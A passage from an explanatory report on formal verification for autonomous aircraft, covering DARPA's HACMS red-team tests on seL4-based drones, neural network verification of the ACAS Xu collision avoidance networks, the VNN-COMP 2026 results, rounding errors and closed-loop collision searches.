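The red team began with six weeks of unrestricted access to the original aircraft, their documentation and source code. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and took control of the aircraft. The team compromised the Little Bird in less than an hour by exploiting configuration and memory errors in third-party components. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025).

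In the first 18-month phase, the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They proved that the new software was memory-safe, that it dropped every malformed or unauthenticated message, and that the motor controller would eventually act on every authenticated, well-formed message that reached the aircraft. The red team had another six weeks with full access to the source code and failed to break in by radio.

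The attackers started with more access in the second phase. The researchers added a second computer to the quadcopter, with an unverified camera program in a Linux partition. They gave the red team administrator rights inside that partition, so the attackers could run any code there. In six weeks, the attackers could not get out of the partition or disrupt the flight of either aircraft. During one flight of the quadcopter, their attack destroyed the camera program, but all flight-critical functions continued to work.

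In April 2017, the team repeated the attack in which hackers had entered an unsecured quadcopter through its camera software and replaced its encryption keys. On the verified version, the attackers found only blank memory where the keys had been accessible before. They then started a program that copies itself until it overloads the computer. The program crashed the Linux virtual machine and the camera software, but the operator still controlled the aircraft and restarted the virtual machine by radio within seconds.

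In February 2017, the red team attacked the Little Bird from inside the aircraft by plugging a miniature computer into the USB socket used for logging flight data. The device emulated a keyboard and repeatedly sent commands to fold away the surveillance camera. The attack worked on the original software, but on the new software seL4 confined it to the data-logging partition and the camera kept working.

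The red team found no exploitable vulnerability in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft. Its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, called the aircraft "resilient against most forms of attack". A proof rules out only attacks that would have to violate a proved property, but later accounts make broader claims. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* calls the quadcopter's software unhackable after hackers at the DEF CON security conference also failed to break it, and DARPA writes that a proof of what software does and does not do "implies someone cannot hack it". The red-team tests are still strong evidence, because hackers with the same knowledge of the source code easily broke into the original aircraft but failed against the rebuilt ones.

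As a sign of the team's confidence, DARPA also cites a test in which two pilots flew aboard the Little Bird helicopter during an attack. However, the safety pilot could switch off the autonomous system and take over, so the pilots' lives did not depend entirely on the proofs.

### The parts without proofs

The level of assurance differed within each aircraft.

| Part | Quadcopter | Little Bird |
|---|---|---|
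| Kernel of the mission computer | seL4 | seL4 |
| Main mission software | Ivory, with device drivers in handwritten C | Ivory |
| Camera software | Unverified, in a Linux partition | Unverified, in a Linux partition |
| Operating system of the flight computer | eChronos, partly verified | VxWorks, a commercial system without a proof |
| Flight control code | Ivory | Ivory for following waypoints and for input and output; older C code for the inner control loop |

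seL4 did not support the type of processor in the Little Bird's flight computer. Cofer and colleagues considered VxWorks acceptable there because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The engineers kept the inner control loop because an attacker could reach it only through code they had rewritten.

The proof of seL4 also depends on the processor. The quadcopter's mission computer had an ARM processor, for which the team completed a proof of the C code, including the functions that run virtual machines. The Little Bird's had an Intel processor. In September 2017, the proof for seL4's 64-bit Intel version still contained unproven assumptions about the C code. Neither proof covered the hardware unit that stops devices such as network cards from writing directly into protected memory.

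The tools that produced the code were another gap, because nobody had proved that the Ivory compiler always generates memory-safe C, and most of Trusted Build was unverified. During development, Ivory's code treated one block of memory as 300 bytes long, but Trusted Build had reserved only 67. When the program cleared the block, it overwrote the next 233 bytes, including a return address, and crashed. Ivory was designed to prevent this kind of error, but the error occurred at the interface between the two tools' code.

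Device drivers caused the most delay. A useful proof about a driver requires an accurate model of the device, which hardware makers usually do not supply. Even their data sheets often contained errors. One driver failed to clear a signal from the communication hardware. Under heavy load, this delayed other tasks until the quadcopter failed. The team found the cause two weeks before a demonstration.

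Experience with CompCert, a C compiler that researchers proved correct, also suggests that errors remain mainly in what the proofs don't cover. Fisher and colleagues describe a project that tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. The bugs in CompCert were in an unverified part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the testers found no errors in the verified middle section of the kind they had found in every other compiler.

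### Isolation and wrong answers

The quadcopter's camera program found objects of a chosen colour and drew boxes around them. Only the positions of these boxes could pass from the Linux partition to the rest of the system. An aircraft can likewise run a neural network as an untrusted program in a virtual machine. Attackers who take over the neural network's software still cannot reach the encryption keys or the motor controller.

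But an aircraft that flies by camera has to use the network's output, and the Little Bird's last flight test shows the risk. The helicopter has a mode in which it circles the point its camera is aimed at. Boeing modified the camera software, as a malicious supplier might, so that it reported a false point on a mountain outside the permitted area. The message was well-formed and travelled through a permitted channel, and the aircraft was designed to act on such messages, so seL4 had no basis for blocking it.

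The helicopter was stopped by a geofence, a separate program that compared the aircraft's position and velocity with a rectangle on the map and ordered it to circle in place if it was about to leave. The geofence didn't need to check whether the camera's report was true, because the helicopter could locate itself by satellite and inertial navigation. The geofence would not have detected a false point reported inside the rectangle.

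Boeing also simulated the effect of one wrong value in the flight controller. The Little Bird's software estimates whether the helicopter is on the ground or in the air, and makes weaker stabilising corrections on the ground. When the engineers caused the estimate to be "on the ground" during simulated flight, the helicopter went out of control.

The taxiing aircraft described earlier has less protection than the Little Bird. Suppose its perception network runs in an seL4 partition and may send the controller only two numbers, the cross-track error and the heading error. A filter can reject a cross-track error of 500 m as impossible, but it would accept an estimate that puts the aircraft 2 m to the wrong side of the centre line. A geofence around the runway would need a position accurate to about a metre from a source other than the camera.

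### Checking decisions before flight

Software without exploitable flaws can still make bad decisions. ICAROUS, a NASA prototype for autonomous aircraft, has separate modules for avoiding traffic, respecting geofences and following a flight plan. A module called Cognition sets which task takes priority at each moment. The traffic and geofencing algorithms are formally verified, but correct modules can interact badly. *Verification-Driven Development of ICAROUS Based on Automatic Reachability Analysis* (2017) reports that an early analysis found deadlocks, in which parts of the system wait for each other indefinitely.

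Humphrey and Muñoz (2024), in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, investigated a known problem in which the routine that starts the flight plan did not behave as expected. They used the model checker Spin to model Cognition, the module that guides the aircraft along its route, and the simulator around them. The modelled aircraft takes off, follows a flight plan of fixed length and lands. The model allows one to three time steps to reach each waypoint instead of computing positions, and Spin examines every combination.

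They found three faults in succession. In the first version of the model, the aircraft took off and then never began its flight plan. The flight-plan routine could start only when the mission phase was "flight", and no instruction ever set the phase to that value. The model therefore violated

◇ (phase = flight)

After they added the missing instruction, the aircraft followed its route, but Cognition sent the flight plan repeatedly. With n for the number of times it had been sent, the requirement was

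◇ (n = 1) ∧ □ (n ≤ 1)

They corrected this too. A third check showed that when the landing routine took over, the system marked the flight-plan routine as finished without running its closing steps. The fourth version satisfied all the requirements.

A counterexample from a model checker can come from a mistake in the design, the model or the formula, and a person has to work out which. Humphrey and Muñoz also left out traffic and geofences, and their model contains no attacker. The results concern the order of the software's actions on an undisturbed flight.

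Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, vary the surroundings instead. They take a fixed set of rules for flying a mission and ask whether it is safe in every environment within stated limits. The model includes the aircraft's movement in three dimensions, its battery, altitude limits, obstacles and no-fly zones. An SMT solver chooses the environment and the flight together. In outline, it looks for an environment E and a sequence of states s₀, …, sₖ such that

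Allowed(E) ∧ Start(s₀) ∧ Step(E, s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(E, sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬Safe(E, s₀, …, sₖ)

If the solver finds a solution, the engineer gets a specific arrangement of obstacles and no-fly zones and the flight that fails in it. If no solution exists, the mission is safe in every permitted environment for up to k steps.

This result would also hold if an adversary placed the obstacles, as long as the arrangement stayed within the limits. But a proof for up to three obstacles does not cover a fourth, and the model does not include perception errors. A solver could report that no unsafe flight exists while the real aircraft flies into an obstacle that its camera missed.

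### What the proofs cost

Fisher and colleagues report that designing and programming the seL4 kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took another 11, and improving the proof tools took nine more. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C, and the proof has about 480,000 lines. At 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, a full proof of the Little Bird's original mission software, which had 87,000 lines of C++, would have taken about 96 person-years. HACMS avoided this by fully proving the kernel correct, proving weaker properties of the critical components, and leaving the rest in partitions.

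The effort a proof takes depends heavily on how easy it is to define correct behaviour. The CompCert compiler took only three person-years, although it is also a practical product. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why a compiler takes less work than a kernel. Correctness has a short definition for a compiler, since the translated program must behave as the original does, while a kernel needs a long one. A compiler also works in separate stages that researchers can prove correct one at a time, whereas the parts of a kernel depend closely on each other. A perception network is a poor candidate for proof on both counts, because it has no full definition of correct behaviour and nobody has specified separate tasks for its layers.

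Verified software can be slightly slower. A standard message between programs takes 227 processor cycles in seL4, against 206 in a comparable unverified kernel. The Little Bird's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the Little Bird, with some help from the researchers, so people other than the inventors can use the methods. However, the tools were slow and unfinished. Rebuilding the system after a change could take more than 20 minutes, and faults were hard to trace because tools had generated much of the code. In 2025, DARPA still listed the steep learning curve and less polished tools as drawbacks. Its PROVERS programme is developing tools that guide ordinary engineers and reduce the work of repairing proofs when software changes. The effort figures for seL4 and CompCert date from 2017 or earlier, so similar proofs may take less effort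 with current tools.

As part of PROVERS, Collins Aerospace (2025), the successor to Rockwell Collins, ran its software for coordinating several unmanned aircraft in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included real aircraft hardware, not on aircraft in service. The engineers did not have to change or verify the coordination software, so this took much less work than a rewrite. seL4 controls which channels the software can use, but the aircraft still depends on the software to send sensible commands through them.

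## Solver proofs about a single neural network

Much of the research on proofs about neural networks grew out of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks in its research prototype take measured quantities, such as the distance to another aircraft, instead of images, so engineers can write input-output rules for them directly.

### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

ACAS Xu tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven quantities. Five describe the encounter seen from above: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The other two are the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory.

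The designers divided all encounters into a grid and used an optimisation method, rather than hand-written rules, to score each advisory at each grid point, as Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The resulting table needed hundreds of gigabytes. A version with 180 times fewer entries still held 600 million scores for 120 million states and needed more than 2 GB. Existing aircraft computers had room for about 120 MB, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. The researchers therefore trained a 2.4 MB neural network to reproduce the scores.

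The compression changed some of the advisories. The best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can swap them. With ordinary training, the network gave the same turn advisory as the table only 72–74% of the time. Increasing the penalty for errors that could change the order of the scores raised agreement to 90–94%. In millions of simulated encounters, the network performed better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency.

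A later version replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones to save computing time. There is one network for each combination of nine intervals of time until loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*). Each network has five inputs, five outputs, and 300 neurons in six hidden layers. The 45 networks together take up about 3 MB.

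The table cannot completely specify how these networks should behave. Clavière and colleagues point out that a network's expected behaviour is usually given as examples, which define the correct output only at certain points. To cover the inputs in between, researchers need general properties and a way to prove them.

### Properties of the advice

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties that have become a standard test. The third concerns an intruder directly ahead, for which the network must never advise "clear of conflict". The network's advice is the advisory with the lowest score. With x for the five inputs, a and b for the limits that define the encounter, and y for the scores, the property is

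∀x (a ≤ x ≤ b → (y_clear > y_weakLeft ∨ y_clear > y_weakRight ∨ y_clear > y_strongLeft ∨ y_clear > y_strongRight))

A solver looks for a violation, which is an input that satisfies

a ≤ x ≤ b ∧ y_clear ≤ y_weakLeft ∧ y_clear ≤ y_weakRight ∧ y_clear ≤ y_strongLeft ∧ y_clear ≤ y_strongRight

If no such input exists, the property holds for every encounter within the limits, including the infinitely many between the grid points. The other properties have the same form. For example, the fifth requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

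Researchers can also let the training data suggest properties. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, describe a program that groups nearby inputs with the same correct advisory. A solver then checks whether the network gives that advisory throughout the region around each group. One of the proved guarantees, with the inputs rescaled, is

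|x₁ − 0.19| + |x₂ − 0.31| + |x₃ − 0.28| + |x₄ − 0.33| + |x₅ − 0.33| ≤ 0.28 → the advisory is "clear of conflict"

The network has proven guarantees for 177 regions. In 125 of them it always gives the correct advisory, and in the other 52 the proof rules out only certain wrong advisories. Each guarantee can be used in an assume-guarantee contract, but none covers an encounter outside these regions.

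These proofs cover an attacker who can shift the measurements slightly. Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested how large a shift could be without changing one network's advisory at five arbitrary inputs. At two of the inputs, a change of up to 0.025 in each value could not alter the advisory, but a change within 0.05 could. At the other three, even a change of up to 0.1 could not alter it. However, the inputs come from transponder signals, radar and cameras, and an attacker who can imitate the signals of a nonexistent aircraft is not limited to small shifts. A network proven to satisfy all ten properties may then advise a turn to avoid that nonexistent aircraft.

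### From Reluplex to branch and bound

Each hidden neuron in these networks computes a sum z of its inputs, using fixed weights, and outputs relu(z) = max(0, z). The neuron is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. Once every neuron's state is known, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can check quickly. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to examine in turn.

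Reluplex, the method from 2017, avoids most of these combinations by postponing the choice. A network with two hidden neurons shows how it works:

y = relu(x) + relu(−x)

Suppose Reluplex must determine whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. It first sets every value to 0 and then corrects the values that violate a condition. The output y is too low, so it raises y to 0.5. The neurons' outputs must add up to y, so it raises the first neuron's output to 0.5. That output requires an input of 0.5, so it sets x to 0.5. The second neuron then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. Every condition now holds, so x = 0.5 is a solution.

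Reluplex found this answer without assuming that either neuron was active or inactive. When it has repaired the same neuron several times without success, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled the state of all the others.

Even so, the proofs were slow. Reluplex proved the first property, which limits the "clear of conflict" score for a distant and much slower intruder, for 41 of the 45 networks in about four and a half days of total computing time, and timed out on the other four. The second property requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory in similar encounters, and 35 of the 36 networks tested violated it. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the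 previous advisory. A counterexample to the eighth property revealed a real disagreement between the network and the table, which the researchers planned to correct by retraining.

The leading methods today start from bounds. In its simplest form, bound propagation carries a range of values through the network one layer at a time. In the example, let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the property be that y is at most 1.5. Each neuron's output then lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives

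0 ≤ y ≤ 2

This result is correct but too loose to prove the property. The calculation allows both neurons to output 1 at once, although one needs x = 1 and the other x = −1. Splitting the range at x = 0 removes the problem:

- If −1 ≤ x ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y is at most 1.
- If 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y is again at most 1.

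Together the two cases cover every x, so y never exceeds 1 and the property is proved.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The program computes bounds for a region and discards the region if they prove the property. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample there, splits the region and repeats the process on each part. It can split the range of an input, as above, or the state of a neuron. For networks like these, repeatedly splitting neurons will eventually decide any property, apart from rounding errors, but the number of parts can double with each split.

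Better bounds reduce the number of splits. Linear bound propagation encloses each neuron between straight lines in x instead of two constants. For x between −1 and 1, relu(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and relu(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the lines gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel, and the property follows without a split. In larger networks, the gaps left by the lines add up across layers, so splits are still necessary. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the lines to tighten the final bound, includes the constraints from each split when it computes the bounds, and processes many regions at once on a graphics processor.

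### Why some networks stay hard

No known method is fast on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by translating a classic logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not b" becomes 1 − b. For a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

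1 − relu(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 if none is. The network outputs the sum of the results for all n clauses, which can reach n only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that can determine whether the output ever reaches n therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

The inputs must also be exactly 0 or 1, or close to it, since a network accepts fractions. The condition printed in the *Reluplex* paper for this purpose does not work, because it also accepts an input of 0.5. But the argument is easy to repair. For x between 0 and 1, the condition

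x − relu(2x − 1) = 0

holds only at 0 and 1. NP-completeness therefore stands. Anyone can check a counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but a method that found counterexamples quickly for every network would also solve 3-SAT and thousands of other hard problems quickly.

Some stronger claims about how slow such methods must be no longer have support, because they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The refutation doesn't make verifiers fast, because translating a network into a 3-SAT formula can make the problem much larger, which may cancel the gain from a better 3-SAT algorithm.

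NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The networks that engineers want to verify can be much easier, and experiments are needed to measure how much.

### The 2026 competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on the same problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for an undecided problem, and loses 150 points for an incorrect answer. The best tool in each set of problems scores 100, and the others score proportionally.

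*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* ranks 13 tools, up from seven in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN won in both years, scoring 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 in the main track in 2026. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 2,279. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 1,814. The organisers note that the best tools all combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

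The ACAS Xu set has 186 problems, each with a limit of 116 seconds. It applies the first four properties to all 45 networks and each of the other six to a single network. All three leading tools solved every problem, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. For the first property, Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours per successful proof, while Vibecheck took between three and six seconds. The hardware also differs, so better methods do not account for all of the speedup. α,β-CROWN took 0.37 seconds to find a counterexample to the seventh property, which Reluplex could not decide.

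A counterexample in this set does not always mean that the network is dangerous. Of the 47 counterexamples, 39 violate the second property, which the researchers had stopped treating as a requirement. Another six come from three networks that can advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Katz, Barrett and colleagues defined the two properties about such intruders for only 42 networks, but the competition applies them to all 45. An engineer would have to check whether the advice is reasonable in the situations those three networks handle, for instance because the aircraft will remain at different heights for some time.

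The 139 proofs also do not show that the aircraft avoids collisions, because that is a closed-loop property. Bak and Tran (2022) found in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that the networks are unsafe in the closed loop, even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

### Results for perception networks

The same tools can analyse image networks, but the properties they check are much less informative. The table gives results for α,β-CROWN on five sets of image problems, with ACAS Xu for comparison.

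| Problem set | Inputs to the network | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| YOLO (object detection) | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | about 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16 (everyday images) | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | about 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

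Whether a network can be verified depends more on how many of its neurons can switch between active and inactive within the permitted input changes than on how many neurons it has. VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which cover changes to anywhere from one pixel to every pixel. The same tool settled only 38 of 60 problems about much smaller image classifiers, though the proposer had chosen those problems partly because they were hard to decide.

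YOLO networks find objects in a picture and draw boxes around them, as a drone might do to detect people or vehicles. The competition uses a much reduced version that takes colour pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. The robustness property allows a small change to the picture and requires at least one of the network's 845 proposed boxes to keep identifying the same object with enough confidence. This is a weak requirement on the output. Extra boxes around objects that do not exist would not violate it, so an attacker could still make a drone swerve around a phantom obstacle even if its network passes.

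All six properties in the Collins Aerospace set are false, and four tools found counterexamples to all of them within the limit of one hour per property. The network has about as many inputs as a colour picture of 640 by 640 pixels, which is much closer to the size of a real camera image than the inputs in the other sets. Finding counterexamples at this size is useful to engineers, but it does not show that the tools could prove a true property of the same network. The competition report does not describe what the properties require, so the practical significance of the failures is unclear.

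MetaRoom comes closest to real camera movement. Its networks classify 20 kinds of indoor objects, and the properties require the classification to stay the same while the camera moves slightly forwards or backwards or turns slightly to the side. MetaRoom uses a detailed three-dimensional model of the room to compute the images during the movement and the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes. Three tools solved 99 of the 100 problems.

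However, the movements are only about 0.00001 m, or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. At the taxiing aircraft's speed of 5 m/s, the camera covers that distance in two millionths of a second. It moves about 17 cm between two pictures at 30 frames a second, which is more than 16,000 times as far. If each proof covers 0.00001 m in either direction, covering one metre along a single line takes 50,000 proofs. Also covering one degree of rotation, with each proof covering 0.00025 degrees in either direction, raises the number to 100 million for a single scene under one lighting condition.

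Larger movements are hard partly because the property gives each pixel a separate range. The permitted pictures therefore include many that no camera position would produce, and their number grows quickly with the distance moved. A proof is still valid because it also covers the real pictures. But a counterexample may be a picture that the camera could never take, so the six refuted properties may not correspond to real failures. Describing the movements more accurately requires a model that links the picture to the camera's position.

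### Whether the verifier is right

The proof of the seL4 kernel extends down to binary code, but most proofs about neural networks cover only an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers. A computer rounds its results, and the rounding depends on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two computers that add up a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

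Rounding causes errors in two places. The first is the verifier itself. Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so its developers used ordinary rounded arithmetic, monitored the accumulated error and acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an adversary can exploit such errors. They found inputs that violated a complete verifier's robustness claims, and constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. A malicious supplier could in principle deliver such a network with an invalid proof.

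Rounding also occurs on the aircraft, so even a verifier that makes no mistakes about the ideal, full-precision network proves nothing directly about the rounded version that flies. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the full-precision network is therefore the wrong target for verification. The difference between the two versions matters most where two advisories have almost equal scores, which is common in ACAS Xu. Engineers can allow for it by proving a property with a margin larger than any possible rounding error, but they have to calculate the maximum error for the aircraft's own processor and software.

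Rounding also made it hard to decide which tool was right in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated a property's limits by a small tolerance, so the organisers could have to accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample just outside the permitted inputs. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the limits exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software and check the output. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool receives its points, but the result does not count as evidence against a tool that proved the property. According to the competition report, borderline cases can still depend on numerical details.

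The check works only for counterexamples, so when a tool reports that a property holds, the organisers can detect an error only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In a set of 200 problems about vision transformers, a newer type of image network, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, and α,β-CROWN reported 123. The proposers had removed nearly all problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound tools. ACT received full marks and its answers may be correct, but nothing in the competition confirms the 77 additional proofs. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers in other sets.

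A better test uses problems with known answers. One set consists of 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable logic formulas translated into networks, much as in the NP-completeness argument. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 correctly. Another set, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its makers hid from the usual search methods. Vibecheck received no penalty there, but NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received eight. The winner received one, in a set that its own developers had proposed. Across the main track, the organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools at least once. They also penalise missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every penalty means a false proof. Many of the 955 penalties for one tool, Agate, came from a late bug in its output.

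A tool can give correct answers without being sound. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation, so it can miss the rare failures an attacker would look for. Its developer states that these answers are not proofs. It still gave 115 correct "holds" answers on the ACAS Xu problems and received no penalties, but two of its answers on a set of image-generating networks were penalised.

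The organisers eventually want to require tools to produce a proof with every "holds" answer. A small, separate program could then check each step, as Isabelle/HOL does for seL4, and engineers would no longer have to trust a large and fast-changing verifier. This would matter especially for tools such as Vibecheck, whose code an AI agent wrote. The proof would still describe a network with exact arithmetic unless it also accounted for rounding on the aircraft's computer.

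## Proofs about neural networks in the control loop

A network can pass every open-loop check and still steer an aircraft into a collision, because each check covers a single output and a collision usually results from a series of them. Suppose a collision avoidance network advises a left turn and, one second later, a right turn. Either turn might avoid the intruder if the aircraft kept to it, and a solver could prove that each output satisfies its property. But if the network keeps alternating, the aircraft flies almost straight ahead. The open-loop properties also leave out how quickly the aircraft turns and where the intruder goes next. A closed-loop proof has to include both and cover every sequence of advisories the network could give.

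### Searching backward from a collision

Bak and Tran attempted such a proof for the 45 ACAS Xu networks under assumptions that favour the system. The aircraft has exact data on all positions and speeds and follows each advisory immediately, at exactly the advised turn rate. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Real encounters are harder, so a system should at least be safe under these conditions.

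An encounter begins when the aircraft and an intruder are more than 60,760 ft (18.5 km) apart, just outside the system's range. Coming within 500 ft of each other horizontally with no vertical separation counts as a near mid-air collision. The aircraft's speed can range from 100 to 1,200 ft/s, and the intruder's can be up to 1,200 ft/s.

Analysing the networks over continuous ranges of inputs would be slow, so Bak and Tran changed the system slightly by rounding the relative position, heading and speeds to a grid before passing them to a network. Each grid cell then produces a single input, so one run of the network gives the advice for the whole cell. This works for networks of any size or type, as long as they have few inputs.

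The search starts from the near mid-air collisions and works backward in time. With a grid of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, the number of collision cells is

4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200

The factors count the positions, the aircraft's own speeds, the intruder's speeds, the headings, the possible last advisories, and whether the aircraft fly at the same height throughout or approach each other vertically. For each cell, the program does the following:

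1. It runs the motion backward for one second, at the turn rate of the last advisory, to find where the aircraft must have been.
2. It runs the networks on every grid cell that overlaps those earlier positions, and keeps the cells where they would have given that advisory.
3. It repeats the process from the cells that remain.

If the backward search reaches a separation of more than 60,760 ft, it has found a path from an ordinary start to a collision. If every path ends before that, the rounded system is safe.

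A path in the rounded system may not exist in the original, so the researchers replayed each one without rounding. If the replay ended safely, they made the grid finer and searched again. They proved that this procedure eventually either verifies that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision that occurs with the original networks. The procedure usually found a real collision in less than a minute.

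### Collisions with perfect sensors

Bak and Tran describe four encounters in which the original networks fail.

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Duration (s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 58 | The aircraft starts turning as soon as the intruder is in range, but is too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | 61 | The aircraft is already clear, and the advisories turn it into the intruder's path |
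| 964 | 1,198 | 75 | The networks keep advising a right turn in the last seconds, when stopping the turn would probably have avoided the collision |
| 111 | 390 | 159 | The advice flips from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

The encounter at 114 ft/s is the most worrying. Both aircraft are at the same height. The slow aircraft is about 2,200 ft to the left of the intruder's line of flight and is heading 17 degrees away from it. The intruder is approaching from more than 61,000 ft behind. If neither aircraft turned, they would pass about 4,300 ft apart.

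After seven seconds, the networks advise a weak right turn, toward the intruder's line, and repeat this advice 47 times in a row. The aircraft turns parallel to the line and then toward it. When the intruder is 7,600 ft away, the advice changes to a strong right turn for most of the remaining seconds. At the end the two aircraft are 254 ft apart. Advising "clear of conflict" throughout would have prevented the collision. The property about an intruder directly ahead never applies, because the intruder comes from behind.

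The 159-second encounter probably has a different cause. The networks receive the direction to the intruder as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. When the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, the angle jumps from one end of this range to the other, although the intruder has hardly moved. The advice flips at that moment. A proof that small changes in the inputs cannot alter the advice would not cover this case, because the two angles are numerically far apart.

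Designers often judge collision avoidance systems by simulating many encounters and comparing the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. Random simulation also finds few of the failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters and found an average of 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft stayed at the same height. When the height difference was changing, they found only seven collisions in 150 million encounters, none with the aircraft's own speed above 343 ft/s. The backward search found one at 964 ft/s. These failures may be too rare to matter much in ordinary traffic, but an attacker who flies the intruder can choose the encounter.

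The researchers also proved that the rounded system avoids all near mid-air collisions if the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. The proof used a finer grid of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. These speeds are close to the speed of sound, and most unmanned aircraft fly far more slowly.

The proof applies to the rounded system, not to the original networks. An engineer could make it apply to the aircraft by installing the rounding step on board, which usually reduces performance slightly. The analysis also measures separation only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 ft/s cross the 1,000 ft-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between two measurements. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the set of collision states would extend the method to continuous time.

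All of these results concern an early research prototype and are not evidence that the fielded system is unsafe.

### Guarantees for simpler networks

Closed-loop proofs can succeed for neural networks at ordinary speeds. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) created two open-source example systems inspired by early versions of the ACAS X family, parts of which were not public. VerticalCAS advises an aircraft to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS advises it to turn. No aircraft uses either system.

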